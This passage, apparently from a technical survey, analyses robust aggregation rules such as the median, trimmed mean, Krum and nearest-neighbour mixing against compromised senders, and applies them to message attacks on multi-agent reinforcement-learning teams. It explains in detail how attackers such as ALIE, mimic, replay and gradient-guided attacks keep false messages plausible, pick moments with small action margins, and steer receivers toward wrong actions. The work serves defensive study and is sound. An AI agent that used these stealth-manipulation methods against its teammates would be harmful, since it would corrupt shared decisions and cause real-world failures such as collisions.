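These errors depend on the four honest numbers chosen. For a limit that holds whatever the honest senders report, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, defined $(f, \kappa)$-robustness. Let $F$ be an aggregator, $S$ any set of $n - f$ senders and $\bar m_S$ the average of their messages. $F$ is $(f, \kappa)$-robust if, for all possible messages and every such set,

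$$\lVert F(m_1, \dots, m_n) - \bar m_S \rVert^2 \leq \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{n-f} \sum_{i \in S} \lVert m_i - \bar m_S \rVert^2$$

When $S$ is the set of honest senders, the left side is the squared error of the pooled value and the sum on the right is the variance of the honest messages. The definition covers every $S$ because the receiver doesn't know which senders are honest. If the robustness coefficient is $\kappa$, the error is at most $\sqrt{\kappa}$ standard deviations of the honest messages.

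Allouah and colleagues proved a value of $\kappa$ for each of the common aggregators and a lower bound that holds for every aggregator. The last three columns of the table below give $\sqrt{\kappa}$ for small teams.

| Aggregator | $\kappa$ | 1 of 20 compromised | 1 of 5, or 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | $\frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ | 0.59 | 1.63 | 6.00 |
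| Median | $4\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 2.11 | 2.67 | 6.00 |
| Krum | $6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ | 2.52 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| Floor for any aggregator | $\frac{f}{n-2f}$ | 0.24 | 0.58 | 1.41 |

The first three rows give upper limits on the error, which may be smaller in practice. The Krum row applies to a slightly adapted version that ignores each message's $f$ furthest neighbours instead of $f + 1$. The difference can matter in a small team. In the five-message example, the adapted version outputs the honest 1.10 when given 1.15.

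The variance and squared error here are both summed over all coordinates. Suppose a message has 64 coordinates, each with an honest standard deviation of 0.1. The total standard deviation is then $0.1 \times \sqrt{64} = 0.8$, so an error of 0.58 standard deviations is a vector of length 0.46. That error shifts each coordinate by 0.058 if it is spread evenly, but shifts a single coordinate by 4.6 times its own standard deviation if it is concentrated there. The median and the trimmed mean rule out such concentration because their limits also hold for each coordinate separately. Krum's limit holds only for the whole vector, which matters if the receiver's choice of action depends on a few coordinates.

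### Why no aggregator can avoid the error

A five-sender example proves the floor. Suppose four senders report 0 and the fifth reports 1. If the fifth is compromised, the honest messages are all 0 and their variance is zero, so a robust rule has to output 0. But the rule receives the same five messages if the fifth sender is honest and one of the other four is compromised, so it still outputs 0. The honest messages are then 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, and the output is wrong by 0.58 standard deviations.

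With $n - f$ zeros and $f$ ones, the same argument gives an honest mean of $f/(n-f)$ and an honest variance of $f(n-2f)/(n-f)^2$ in the second case. Dividing the squared error by the variance gives

$$\kappa \geq \frac{f^2/(n-f)^2}{f(n-2f)/(n-f)^2} = \frac{f}{n-2f}$$

In the second case, the compromised sender reports the same value as most honest senders, so no check on the value itself could flag the message. The message does harm by helping to outvote an honest sender that saw something the others missed.

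This proof requires a perfect answer whenever the honest senders agree, but a rule could instead output 0.1 and accept a small error in both cases. *Learning from History*, by Karimireddy and colleagues, gives an argument that does not require a perfect answer. In it, $\delta$ is the largest share of senders that may be compromised, and $\rho^2$ is a limit on the expected squared difference between two honest messages. The argument compares two situations.

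In the first, every sender is honest. Each independently sends the high value $\rho/\sqrt{\delta}$ with probability $\delta/2$ and otherwise sends 0. The expected value of an honest message, which is what the receiver wants to know, is

$$\frac{\delta}{2} \cdot \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\delta}} = \frac{\rho\sqrt{\delta}}{2}$$

In the second situation, every honest sender sends 0, so the right answer is 0. The attacker draws a random number from the same distribution as the count of high values in the first situation, and has that many compromised senders send $\rho/\sqrt{\delta}$. It needs $\delta n/2$ of them on average and controls $\delta n$, so by Markov's inequality it has enough at least half the time. When it does, the receiver gets the same collection of messages in both situations. Knowing who sent the high values doesn't help the receiver tell the situations apart, because it doesn't know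 which senders are compromised.

Any single output must therefore serve for two right answers that lie $\rho\sqrt{\delta}/2$ apart, so it must miss one of them by at least $\rho\sqrt{\delta}/4$. Karimireddy and colleagues state the theorem with a squared error of $\delta\rho^2$. Their proof gives a smaller constant, because the squared gap between the two answers is $\delta\rho^2/4$ and a rule that outputs the midpoint has a squared error of only $\delta\rho^2/16$. The error still grows in proportion to $\rho\sqrt{\delta}$.

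For example, suppose there are 20 senders, at most four of them compromised, and the high value is 10. A typical set of messages has 18 zeros and two tens. The right answer is 1 if everyone is honest and 0 if the two tens are false, so a receiver that settles on 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 either way.

The unavoidable damage is therefore proportional to the spread of the honest messages, and it grows with the compromised share. When few senders are compromised, it is roughly $\sqrt{f/n}$ standard deviations, so halving the compromised share lowers it by about 30%. Adding senders doesn't reduce it if the share stays the same, so it is equal for 2 compromised senders out of 10 and 1 out of 5. The argument assumes that the receiver has only one step's messages. A robot's own view of the target, or a memory of what each teammate sent before, could help it tell which of the two situations it is in.

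An attack called mimic applies the outvoting idea. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) had five of 25 workers copy one honest worker while the group trained a model on MNIST. Accuracy was 90.4% with Krum and 90.8% with the median when all the workers had similar data, but fell to 37.3% and 64.3% when their data differed. Plain averaging stayed at about 93% in both cases. The compromised workers sent only copies of honest updates, and the harm they did depended on how much the honest workers differed.

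### Exact worst cases for the median and the trimmed mean

The upper bounds proved in 2023 can be far too high. With 4 of 10 senders compromised, the bound for the median is six standard deviations. The median cannot actually be more than $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ standard deviations from the honest mean, because it always lies within the range of the six honest values, and none of six numbers can be further than that from their mean. Bareilles and colleagues therefore define $\kappa^*$ as the smallest valid coefficient for a given aggregator, which is the worst ratio of squared error to variance that any set of messages can produce. They show that some bounds previously described as tight are loose. They leave the exact values for the median and the trimmed mean as an open problem, but both values follow from a short calculation because the two rules treat each coordinate separately.

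Raising any one message never lowers the trimmed mean. The attacker therefore pushes it highest by placing all $f$ of its messages at or above the top honest value. The rule drops those and the $f$ lowest honest values, and averages the other $n - 2f$ honest ones. For a given spread, this average is furthest from the honest mean when the $f$ lowest values are all equal and the rest are all equal too. If the low ones lie a distance $a$ below the honest mean, the others lie $fa/(n-2f)$ above it. The honest variance is then $fa^2/(n-2f)$, and

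$$\kappa^*_{\mathrm{trim}} = \frac{f^2a^2/(n-2f)^2}{fa^2/(n-2f)} = \frac{f}{n-2f}$$

This equals the floor, so no aggregator has a better worst case than the trimmed mean when the designer knows $f$.

For the median to lie above the honest mean by some distance $t$, at least half of all messages must be at or above it, and the attacker can supply only $f$ of them. The rest must be honest values at least $t$ above their own mean. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, limits how large $t$ can be for a given spread. With an odd number of senders, it gives

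$$\kappa^*_{\mathrm{med}} = \frac{n-1}{n-2f+1}$$

If $n$ is even and the median is the midpoint of the two middle values, the result is $(n-2)/(n-2f+2)$. The worst case is an honest team split into two nearly equal camps, where the compromised senders decide which camp the median falls in. Allouah and colleagues used such a split to prove that the coefficients of the median and Krum never drop below one third, however small the compromised share. In a team of 100, a single compromised sender can move the median by 0.99 standard deviations, compared with a floor of 0.10.

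The table compares these worst cases with the case where honest messages follow a normal distribution. The normal columns give the average error when the attacker always sends a value higher than every honest sender's, which causes the largest error possible against these two rules. All figures are in standard deviations.

| Compromised | Trimmed mean, worst case (also the floor) | Median, worst case | Trimmed mean, normal messages | Median, normal messages |
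|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 4 of 10 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With normally distributed messages, the median is slightly better than the trimmed mean, and one compromised sender among 20 barely matters. The median does much worse when honest messages fall into clusters. Clusters may well form when teammates see different things, as they did in the vectors that CommNet's cars sent at the traffic junction.

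### Krum and Multi-Krum

No such short calculation works for Krum, because its choice depends on all the distances at once. Bareilles and colleagues slightly lowered Krum's upper bound by replacing the factor of 6 with $(\sqrt{2}+1)^2 \approx 5.83$, and raised its lower bound to the same formula as the median's exact value. They were also the first to prove that Multi-Krum is robust. For the version that averages the $n - f$ lowest-scoring messages, they showed that $\kappa^*$ is at least $4f/(n-2f)$ when fewer than a third of the senders are compromised, which is twice the floor when measured in standard deviations.

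| Compromised | Floor | Krum, worst case between | Multi-Krum, worst case between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 0.24 | 0.95 and 2.48 | 0.47 and 1.39 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.58 | 1.00 and 2.79 | 1.15 and 2.11 |

A simple example gives the lower bound for Multi-Krum. Suppose the honest senders report −1, 0, 0 and 0, and the compromised one reports 0.99. The honest −1 is slightly further from the majority than 0.99 is, so Multi-Krum discards it and averages the other four messages. The result is about 0.25, whereas the honest mean is −0.25. The attacker shifts the average both by causing an honest message to be removed and by adding its own.

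These ranges show a clear benefit from averaging several messages only when the compromised share is small. When one sender in five is compromised, the two ranges overlap too much to tell which rule has the better worst case.

### The cost of expecting too many attackers

The trimmed mean reaches the floor only if it drops the right number of messages, and a team designer rarely knows how many teammates an attacker will control. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) shows that the error can be unlimited if there are more compromised senders than the $\hat f$ the filter allows for. For instance, if two compromised senders both report 100 and the honest values are lower, a trimmed mean that drops one message from each end still includes one of the false reports.

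If there are fewer than $\hat f$, the error stays limited, but the floor depends on the designer's guess as well as on the true number:

$$\kappa \geq \frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f}$$

A rule that withstands any $\hat f$ false messages will also ignore up to $\hat f$ honest ones that disagree with the rest. In a team of ten with one compromised sender, a filter set for one false message has a floor of 0.35 standard deviations. Setting it for four raises the floor to 0.89. Even if every sender is honest, the filter set for four can be wrong by 0.82 standard deviations, whereas plain averaging would be exact.

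Filtering can reduce accuracy when honest workers have different data. In MNIST experiments with 20 honest workers, no attacker and some digits much rarer than others, Karimireddy and colleagues measured 98.8% accuracy with averaging, 89.9% with Krum and 80.4% with the median. The models trained with Krum and the median had effectively learned to recognise only the most common digits. When all the workers had similar data, both filters were within about one percentage point of averaging.

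### Mixing each message with its neighbours

Krum and the median have poor worst cases because each of them can settle on a single message, or on one camp, and ignore the rest. Allouah and colleagues address this with nearest-neighbour mixing, a step that comes before the aggregator. It replaces each message with the average of the $n - f$ messages closest to it, including itself:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{n-f} \sum_{j \in N(i)} m_j$$

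where $N(i)$ is that set of closest messages. The aggregator then pools the mixed messages $y_1, \dots, y_n$ as usual.

In the five-message example, each message is averaged with its three nearest neighbours. If the attacker sends 100, it is not among the three nearest neighbours of any honest message, so all four honest messages become 1.0, the honest mean. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum then all return 1.0. If the attacker sends 1.15 instead, the mixed messages are 0.9875 twice and 1.0875 three times. Mixing lowers Krum's output from 1.15 to 1.09 and the median from 1.10 to 1.09, and leaves the trimmed mean at about 1.05. Mixing therefore gives the attacker a further reason to hide, because it removes the effect of the extreme message completely but only weakens the effect of the hidden one.

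Allouah and colleagues proved that mixing changes an aggregator's coefficient from $\kappa$ to at most

$$\kappa' \leq \frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa + 1)$$

The factor $f/(n-f)$ and the floor both shrink as the compromised share falls. With one compromised sender in 100, mixing limits the median's error to 0.40 standard deviations, compared with 0.99 without it.

The formula gives no guarantee for small teams, because with the ceilings from 2023, $\kappa'$ is smaller than $\kappa$ only if fewer than about one sender in ten is compromised. In the five-message example, mixing can even increase the attacker's effect. If the attacker sends 1.39, the three highest messages all have it among their nearest neighbours, and the median rises to almost 1.15 after mixing, compared with 1.10 without mixing. To achieve this, the attacker has to send a value 2.5 standard deviations from the honest mean, which is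 too far to stay hidden among the honest messages.

Mixing performed better in experiments than the formula suggests. Allouah and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them compromised, and data that differed sharply between workers. They tried five attacks, including a version of ALIE with an optimised shift. Accuracy without an attack was 98.0%. The table also includes the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the messages.

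| Aggregator | ALIE, no mixing | ALIE, with mixing | Worst of five attacks, no mixing | Worst of five attacks, with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 78.3% | 10.2% | 70.1% |
| Median | 68.7% | 80.5% | 19.5% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 76.2% | 79.0% | 27.5% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 92.0% | 81.3% | 57.9% | 75.3% |

Mixing improved Krum most, raising its accuracy under ALIE from no better than guessing to 78.3%. It made the geometric median worse against ALIE but raised every aggregator's worst result. The trimmed mean also improved greatly, even though no rule has a better worst case. Allouah and colleagues suspect an average-case analysis would explain this. A worst-case coefficient is evidently a poor predictor of how a rule performs on the messages it usually receives.

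An older alternative, which Karimireddy and colleagues call bucketing, sorts the messages into random groups and pools the group averages. This also makes the honest inputs more alike, but only on average, and one compromised message corrupts the average of its whole group. If five senders are grouped in pairs with one left over, one compromised sender affects one of three group averages instead of one of five messages. In the experiment above, bucketing with the median reached 55.9% under ALIE, well below the median alone.

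Chen and colleagues later proved that mixing followed by Krum stays within a factor of 84 of the floor for every $f \leq \hat f$. That is a factor of about nine in standard deviations, so the result shows how the error scales but gives a small team little practical assurance. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) treats nearest-neighbour mixing as part of a wider family of methods, some of which allow tighter guarantees.

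### Which part of the honest spread matters in training

The floor for a single pooling step carries over to training, where honest workers disagree because their gradients contain random noise that changes every round and because their data differ in lasting ways. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, proved that without averaging over time, both sources leave a permanent error proportional to $\kappa$ times their variance, as long as the differences between workers don't grow too fast with the gradient. If each worker instead sends a running average of its recent gradients (momentum), the error from noise disappears as training goes on. The error from lasting differences remains, and they proved that it is unavoidable for the methods they studied.

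Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) had already proved lower limits on the permanent error for a broad class of training methods, and designed methods that come close to those limits, in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*. Neither result covers how far one message can move a robot's estimate of a target, but the same distinction applies to sensor noise and viewpoint. Two robots with noisy cameras will agree better if each averages several frames before it reports, so a hidden message has to stay closer to their reports to go unnoticed. Averaging frames won't reduce the disagreement when a robot honestly reports a different picture because it is standing behind a wall.

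## What changes when the attack targets messages instead of gradients

ALIE works wherever several senders report lists of numbers and a receiver pools them. An attacker can therefore use it in a team at a single time step by having every compromised teammate send the estimated mean of the honest messages plus or minus $z$ standard deviations. The parts of the gradient and message attacks correspond as follows:

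| Federated learning | Team of agents |
|---|---|
| Worker | Teammate that sends messages |
| Gradient or updated parameters | Message vector |
| Server | Each receiver, separately |
| Pooled update to the shared model | Pooled message, which feeds the receiver's policy |
| Training round | Time step |
| Model weights, which carry harm forward | State of the world, and any memory the receiver keeps |
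| Lost accuracy | Worse actions and lost reward |

*On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (2024) studies a setting partway between attacks on gradients and attacks on messages. Its agents have no server, and each one pools what its neighbours send. But they exchange the parameters they are learning, so harm still carries over from round to round.

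Replacing the server with many receivers helps the defender because each receiver has its own observation, which the attacker can't alter. But it also gives a false message more ways to spread. *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) uses a network in which agents pool the messages they hear and pass the result on, so a false message can reach agents outside the sender's range through honest ones.

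The direction of the shift matters more for messages than for gradients, where pushing against the honest mean reliably slows training. A coordinate of a learned message has no fixed meaning, so raising it may lead the receiver to a worse action, a better one or the same one. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, several attacks on a navigation game altered messages at about a quarter of the time steps and raised the team's reward from 1.56 to about 2, even though the attacker knew the agents' policies.

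### Small teams

With so few senders, ALIE's formula allows only a small shift. The table gives $z$ under the formula in the 2019 preprint and under the corrected version, which counts only honest senders. The last two columns show how far the median moves on average, in standard deviations of the honest messages, if those messages are normally distributed and the attacker knows their exact mean and spread.

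| Compromised | $z$, preprint | $z$, corrected | Median moves by, at preprint $z$ | Most the median can move on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.95 |

With one compromised sender in five, the corrected $z$ is zero, because the attacker needs two of the four honest senders beyond its own value and half of a normal distribution lies above the mean. The attacker can still do harm, because a value too far out to become the median still moves the median to a higher honest message. A shift of one standard deviation moves the median by 0.26 standard deviations on average, which is close to the maximum. Such a message often doesn't stand out, because about half the time at least one of the four honest messages lies further out in the same direction.

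A harder problem for the attacker is finding the mean and the spread. The 24 compromised workers in the preprint's example could estimate both fairly well, but a single compromised teammate has only its own honest message. That message is typically one standard deviation from the true mean, and the attacker can't estimate the spread from it. Even if the attacker knew the spread and added 0.25 standard deviations to its own reading, the result would fall on the wrong side of the honest mean 40% of the time. For the robots in the first example, whose eastings had a spread of 0.22 metres, the intended shift is less than six centimetres.

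Two compromised teammates do only a little better. The average of their messages typically differs from the true mean by 0.71 standard deviations. Their estimate of the spread, using the usual small-sample formula, is less than half the true value 38% of the time and more than 1.5 times it 13% of the time. With four compromised teammates, the typical errors are half a standard deviation for the mean and about 40% for the spread.

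Small teams therefore favour the defender as long as the attacker has to rely on its own messages from one step. In practice the attacker often has more information. A federated worker doesn't normally see other workers' updates, but a compromised teammate receives the honest messages and can learn over many steps how much they usually differ.

### Spread that carries information

Baruch and colleagues say in their abstract that their attack depends on high variance between workers' gradients. When workers train on similar data, most of that variance is noise, and a designer can reduce it by giving each worker more examples per round. Teammates' messages also vary because teammates know different things, and a designer can't remove that variation without removing their reason to communicate.

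Suppose four honest robots report how likely they think it is that something blocks the road ahead. Three can't see around the corner and report 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10. The fourth can see around it and reports 0.90. A compromised fifth robot only has to send 0.05. The median is then 0.05 and the trimmed mean is 0.07, so both lose the warning, while plain averaging gives 0.23 and preserves some of it. The false message is identical to two of the honest ones. The single warning also raises the honest standard deviation to 0.36, so even a report of 0.6 would be within one standard deviation of the honest mean.

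Mitchell and colleagues measured how much a filter can reduce performance when there is no attacker. Six simulated agents had to visit every open cell of a grid, and after 58 steps they had covered 71.9% of it with normal communication and 45.9% with none. When they combined messages with a median instead of a sum, they covered 50.9%, so the median removed about four fifths of the benefit of communicating. Mitchell and colleagues attribute the loss to the median discarding most honest messages, but some of it may come from switching to a median in a network that had learned to use sums.

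Information also changes the shape of the honest spread, and ALIE's table of normal probabilities then gives the wrong $z$. Karimireddy and colleagues give an example of a skewed distribution, with density $3x^{-4}$ for $x \ge 1$. Its mean is 1.5, its standard deviation is 0.87, and its median is 1.26. Even without an attack, the median is 0.28 standard deviations below the mean, however many honest senders there are. This is about as far as the preprint would have an attacker shift its message when one sender in five is an attacker.

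In this example, skewness puts 70% of honest values below the mean, so an attacker pushing downwards has more honest senders beyond its value than the normal table predicts, and one pushing upwards has fewer. But an attacker that shifts its message down by 0.84 standard deviations sends 0.77, which no honest sender could send. A message within one standard deviation of the mean can therefore be out of distribution.

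Clusters produce a similar mismatch. In another of Karimireddy and colleagues' examples, each honest value is either −1 or 1 with equal probability, so the mean is 0. ALIE's message would be about 0.25, which falls between the clusters, where anyone who knew the usual pattern would notice it. An attacker does better by joining the smaller cluster if its vote can make that cluster the larger one. Overall, the attacker benefits when the spread carries information, but it has to copy the pattern of honest messages instead of adding a fixed multiple of their standard deviation.

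### One decision at a time

During training, small shifts add up in a model's weights from one round to the next. But a shift in a message has no lasting effect if the receiver pools only the current messages and picks the same action it would have picked anyway. This is an advantage for the defender, and it means that results from training are weak evidence of how small a shift in a message can be and still do harm.

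Many receivers do keep a memory, however. Suppose a receiver retains nine tenths of its memory at each step and adds the new pooled message. A steady shift of $b$ in the pooled value then builds up to

$$\frac{b}{1 - 0.9} = 10b$$

whereas independent noise of standard deviation $s$ builds up only to $s/\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 2.3s$. A learned memory is more complicated than this, but the same mechanism that helps an agent through a noisy patch can bring back the slow accumulation seen in training.

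Otherwise the harm has to build up through the state of the world. A robot that searches the wrong room loses some time but can turn back. A car collision can't be undone, so an attacker in a task like driving may need to cause only one wrong decision, and it can behave honestly for most of the run while it waits.

An attacker that alters messages can also choose a new direction at every step, because opposite pushes at different steps don't cancel out as they would in a model's weights. The attacker in *Finding the Weakest Link* also chooses which agent to target at each step. To measure how strongly each incoming message affects the score of an agent's actions, it takes the gradient of a loss function with respect to the message and sums the absolute values. It then adds up the few highest totals for each agent, picks the agent with the largest sum, and attacks only if that sum exceeds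 a threshold. This attacker can pick messages on any link, which a single compromised teammate could not do, but a teammate could use the same sums to decide when to lie.

Varying the direction makes the attack harder to expose over time. In training, averaging each worker's gradients over many rounds cancels honest noise and reveals a steady shift, but an attacker that changes direction leaves no steady shift. Honest messages must also change with the situation, so a long-run average of them would be out of date.

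The agents' policies, however, normally stay fixed once they are in use, so an attacker can practise against them. Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a team of six agents to cover a grid, then replaced one with an agent that sought only its own reward and let it learn while the others' policies stayed fixed. It learned to send false reports of the area it had covered, and its teammates' average reward fell from 67.1 to 45.6. When the teammates could train again alongside it, their reward recovered to 60.8. The false messages did not have to stay within the spread of honest ones, so these results are better evidence that fixed policies help an attacker than that stealthy messages can do this much harm.

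### Plausible overall, or plausible now

Whether a message looks ordinary depends on when it is sent. Suppose the robots are chasing a target that can be anywhere in a square field 70 metres wide. Over a long chase, the east-west positions that honest robots report have a standard deviation of about 20 metres, but at any one step the reports agree to within 0.22 metres. An attacker that calculated ALIE's shift from recordings of the whole chase would move its report by five metres. That is a quarter of a standard deviation over the chase, but more than 20 standard deviations at that step.

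The two kinds of spread are related by a standard identity. If $c$ stands for the current situation,

$$\mathrm{Var}(m_k) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(m_k \mid c)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[m_k \mid c]\big)$$

The first term on the right is the average disagreement between honest senders in the same situation, and the second comes from changes in the situation. A message that fits the total variance is plausible overall, but to be plausible given what the receiver sees, it has to fit the distribution for the current $c$, which can be far narrower.

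Mitchell and colleagues build this distinction into their filter, which allows for two kinds of lie as well as the truth. A plausible lie describes a scene the sender could have encountered but that is unrelated to its actual surroundings, and an implausible lie describes a scene it could never have encountered. They tested the filter with six agents that each saw a small patch of a photograph and had to decide together whether it showed an aeroplane or a car. A cautious attacker, which kept its messages within the normal range, reduced accuracy from 75.0% to 54.9%. A filter that checked only the size of each message gave the attacker's messages full weight, and accuracy was 56.3%. When the agents instead checked whether each message agreed with those from nearby positions, accuracy was 73.5%.

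Replaying an old message is the simplest way to be plausible overall, since an honest agent sent it. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* tested this in a StarCraft battle by substituting messages 10 to 30 steps old. Replay did the least harm of the three manipulations tested, probably because old messages still contained useful information. The test also had 90% of genuine messages lost, and an agent that would otherwise receive almost nothing may well be better off with an outdated message.

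How much this difference helps the defender depends on what the receiver can check the message against. A robot that sees the target has little use for a teammate's report and can easily reject a false one, but a robot behind a wall needs the report and can check it only against other messages or its memory. Honest reports are also likely to differ most when the view is poor, so an attacker that waits for poor visibility has a wider range of honest reports to hide among and a receiver that relies more on messages.

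### Messages with no room for a small shift

Some agents can send only a few fixed symbols, or numbers rounded to coarse steps. Rounding can remove a small shift. If the five robots report to the nearest half metre, the honest eastings of 9.7, 9.9, 10.1 and 10.3 become 9.5, 10.0, 10.0 and 10.5. If the attacker shifts its report six centimetres from the honest mean of 10.0, the report rounds back to 10.0. Even if the attacker reports 10.5, as one honest robot does, the median stays at 10.0, whereas without rounding the attacker could raise it to 10.1.

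The attacker has more influence when honest reports fall on both sides of a rounding boundary. If two honest robots report 10.0 and two report 10.5, the attacker's report determines which value the median returns. Rounding therefore makes errors less frequent but larger. Similarly, in a majority vote over symbols, one attacker can settle a tie but has no effect on a unanimous team.

*Finding the Weakest Link* compared agents that shared their full observations with agents that used RIAL, a learned protocol with four possible symbols. In a large traffic simulation, the most harmful attack raised the number of collisions per run from 0.14 to 22 when agents shared observations, but only from 0.16 to 0.67 with RIAL. Each RIAL symbol is a pair of numbers, such as (1, 1) or (1, −1), and the attacker could add any change of length up to 1. Neighbouring symbols are 2 apart, so no altered message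 could match another valid symbol, and a receiver that accepted only exact symbols would have rejected every altered message. The comparison suggests that discrete protocols are robust, but it does not test an attacker that replaces one valid symbol with another.

A small change to a longer discrete message means changing a few fields completely. Each message in the StarCraft test contained 32 variables with 32 categories each, plus the sender's last action. Categories have no mean or standard deviation, so ALIE's formula doesn't apply. One manipulation changed between 10 and 30 of the 33 fields to other valid categories, but the resulting combination might be one that no honest agent would send. When the manipulation changed only 10 fields, the false messages sometimes improved the team's results, because the other 23 fields were still accurate and most genuine messages were missing.

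### What the attacker needs to know

An attacker that knows only its own honest messages can make a false one look ordinary by keeping it close to what it would honestly have sent. But it can't tell which way to shift the message to do harm, and if it controls only one or two senders, it can estimate the honest mean only roughly. Not knowing the policy isn't always a serious handicap. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2025, describes an attack called Misalign that tries to make agents' beliefs about their surroundings diverge, without first training a copy of their policy. In several of 22 tasks, it did at least as much damage as attacks that had trained such a copy. However, Misalign alters the agents' observations, and a compromised teammate that broadcasts one message to everyone can't give each receiver a different false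 picture.

Overheard messages give the attacker a better estimate of the honest mean and spread, though usually one step late. If all agents send at the same moment, the attacker has to choose its message before it hears the others. Ma and Li (2023), in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack on Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use the messages from the previous step, which are usually similar. Their attacker also uses the policy of the agent it controls as a stand-in for the victim's. For each message it received, it calculates the change that would make its own agent less likely to choose its best action. It then averages the directions of these changes and shifts each number in its outgoing message by 0.3 in the resulting direction.

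Ma and Li tested two agents that communicated through CommNet and had to reach a target on a 3-by-3 grid. The attack cut their success rate from 100% to 72.8%, while an earlier attack that did not use the agent's policy cut it to 98.0%. With only two agents, the victim had no other teammate's message to compare with the false one, so the median and the other filters could not have helped. Ma and Li also do not report how much honest messages varied, so readers can't convert a change of 0.3 into a value of $z$.

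The most knowledgeable attacker has the receiver's policy and knows what the receiver sees, hears and remembers, so it can calculate which change to the message would most alter the receiver's action. In the StarCraft test, this attacker caused a significant loss even when it altered only 10 fields per message and sent false messages on each link 10% of the time. The paper calls this attack idealised because a real attacker would rarely know the receiver's internal state.

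Learning the policy may be easier than it sounds because teams often give every agent the same trained network, as with the StarCraft agents and those of Mitchell and colleagues. Capturing one agent then reveals the policy of all the others. Brito and Baquero note that an attacker can also obtain the necessary weights when agents use a shared or self-hosted language model. In such teams, the attacker still has to guess the receiver's current observation and memory from its own view and the messages it hears.

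## From a shifted message to a wrong action and lost reward

A false message lowers the team's reward only if it changes the receiver's action and the new action turns out worse. The receiver converts the pooled message and its own observation into a score for each possible action, and usually takes the action with the highest score. The effect of a shift in the pooled message can disappear at any step between the message and the reward.

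### The action margin

The action margin is the gap between the receiver's score for its best action and its score for the next best. Suppose the robot that can't see the target has to drive around an obstacle, and scores passing on the left at 5.0 and passing on the right at 4.6. The margin is then 0.4. Each metre that the pooled easting moves east raises the right-hand score by two points relative to the left. In the first robot example, a false easting of 10.3 left the median 0.1 metres from the honest mean and Krum's output 0.3 metres from it. The robot still goes left with the median, because the right-hand score gains only 0.2 points on the left, but it goes right with Krum, where the gain is 0.6 and exceeds the margin. The robot loses no reward by going right if the two routes take equally long.

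If the scores are linear in the pooled message, with weights $w_a$ for action $a$, a shift $\delta$ makes the receiver prefer action $b$ to its original choice $a^*$ only if

$$(w_b - w_{a^*}) \cdot \delta > s_{a^*} - s_b$$

where $s_{a^*}$ and $s_b$ are the scores without the shift. A neural network's scores aren't linear, but for small shifts its gradients play the part of the weights. Agents that choose at random, with probabilities based on the scores, have no sharp threshold. Under the usual softmax rule with two actions, an agent with a margin of 2 picks the better action 88% of the time, and one with a margin of 0.1 picks it 52% of the time.

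An attack can also change an action without doing damage. *Finding the Weakest Link* compared ways of choosing when and whom to attack, using traffic simulations in which cars can only stop or go and each collision subtracts 10 points. One method attacked when the ratio of the victim's highest score to its lowest (plus one) was large. Another attacked when the difference between those two scores was large, which is the action margin when there are only two actions. Both altered messages in the same way. The table gives the results when they attacked about half of the time steps.

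| Attack chosen by | Small junction: actions changed | Small junction: reward | Large junction: actions changed | Large junction: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | −1.33 | – | −28.2 |
| Ratio of scores | 100% | −1.54 | 100% | −29.4 |
| Action margin | 38% | −8.03 | 96% | −188.7 |

The attack that changed every action it targeted did almost no harm. The other attack often failed to change the action at the small junction, but did far more damage when it succeeded. This makes sense if the scores predict future reward well, because the margin then measures how much future reward the wrong action would lose.

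If the scores are accurate, a shift that can change the score gap by at most $g$ can therefore only trigger actions that each lose at most $g$ in reward. But some of the paper's attacks raised the team's reward, so the scores were not always accurate. Many agents also learn scores that only rank actions and are not in units of reward, so a small gap can separate a safe action from a disastrous one. And when a message carries important news, such as a car approaching the junction, the scores have to change a lot in response, which makes $g$ large.

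### A directed shift and random noise

Noise in honest teammates' messages also shifts the pooled message, often by more than a hidden attack does. But the attacker can push many coordinates in directions that all favour the same wrong action.

Suppose four honest teammates and one compromised one each send 64 numbers, and the receiver takes the median in each coordinate. The honest values are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. If the attacker always sends a value beyond all four honest ones, the median is the honest value second closest to the attacker's, which on average lies 0.30 standard deviations from the mean in the attacker's direction. Suppose also that the gap between the scores of two actions is a weighted sum of the 64 medians, with every weight either 0.1 or −0.1.

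An attacker that knows the signs of the weights pushes each coordinate the harmful way, and the effects add up:

$$64 \times 0.1 \times 0.297 \approx 1.9$$

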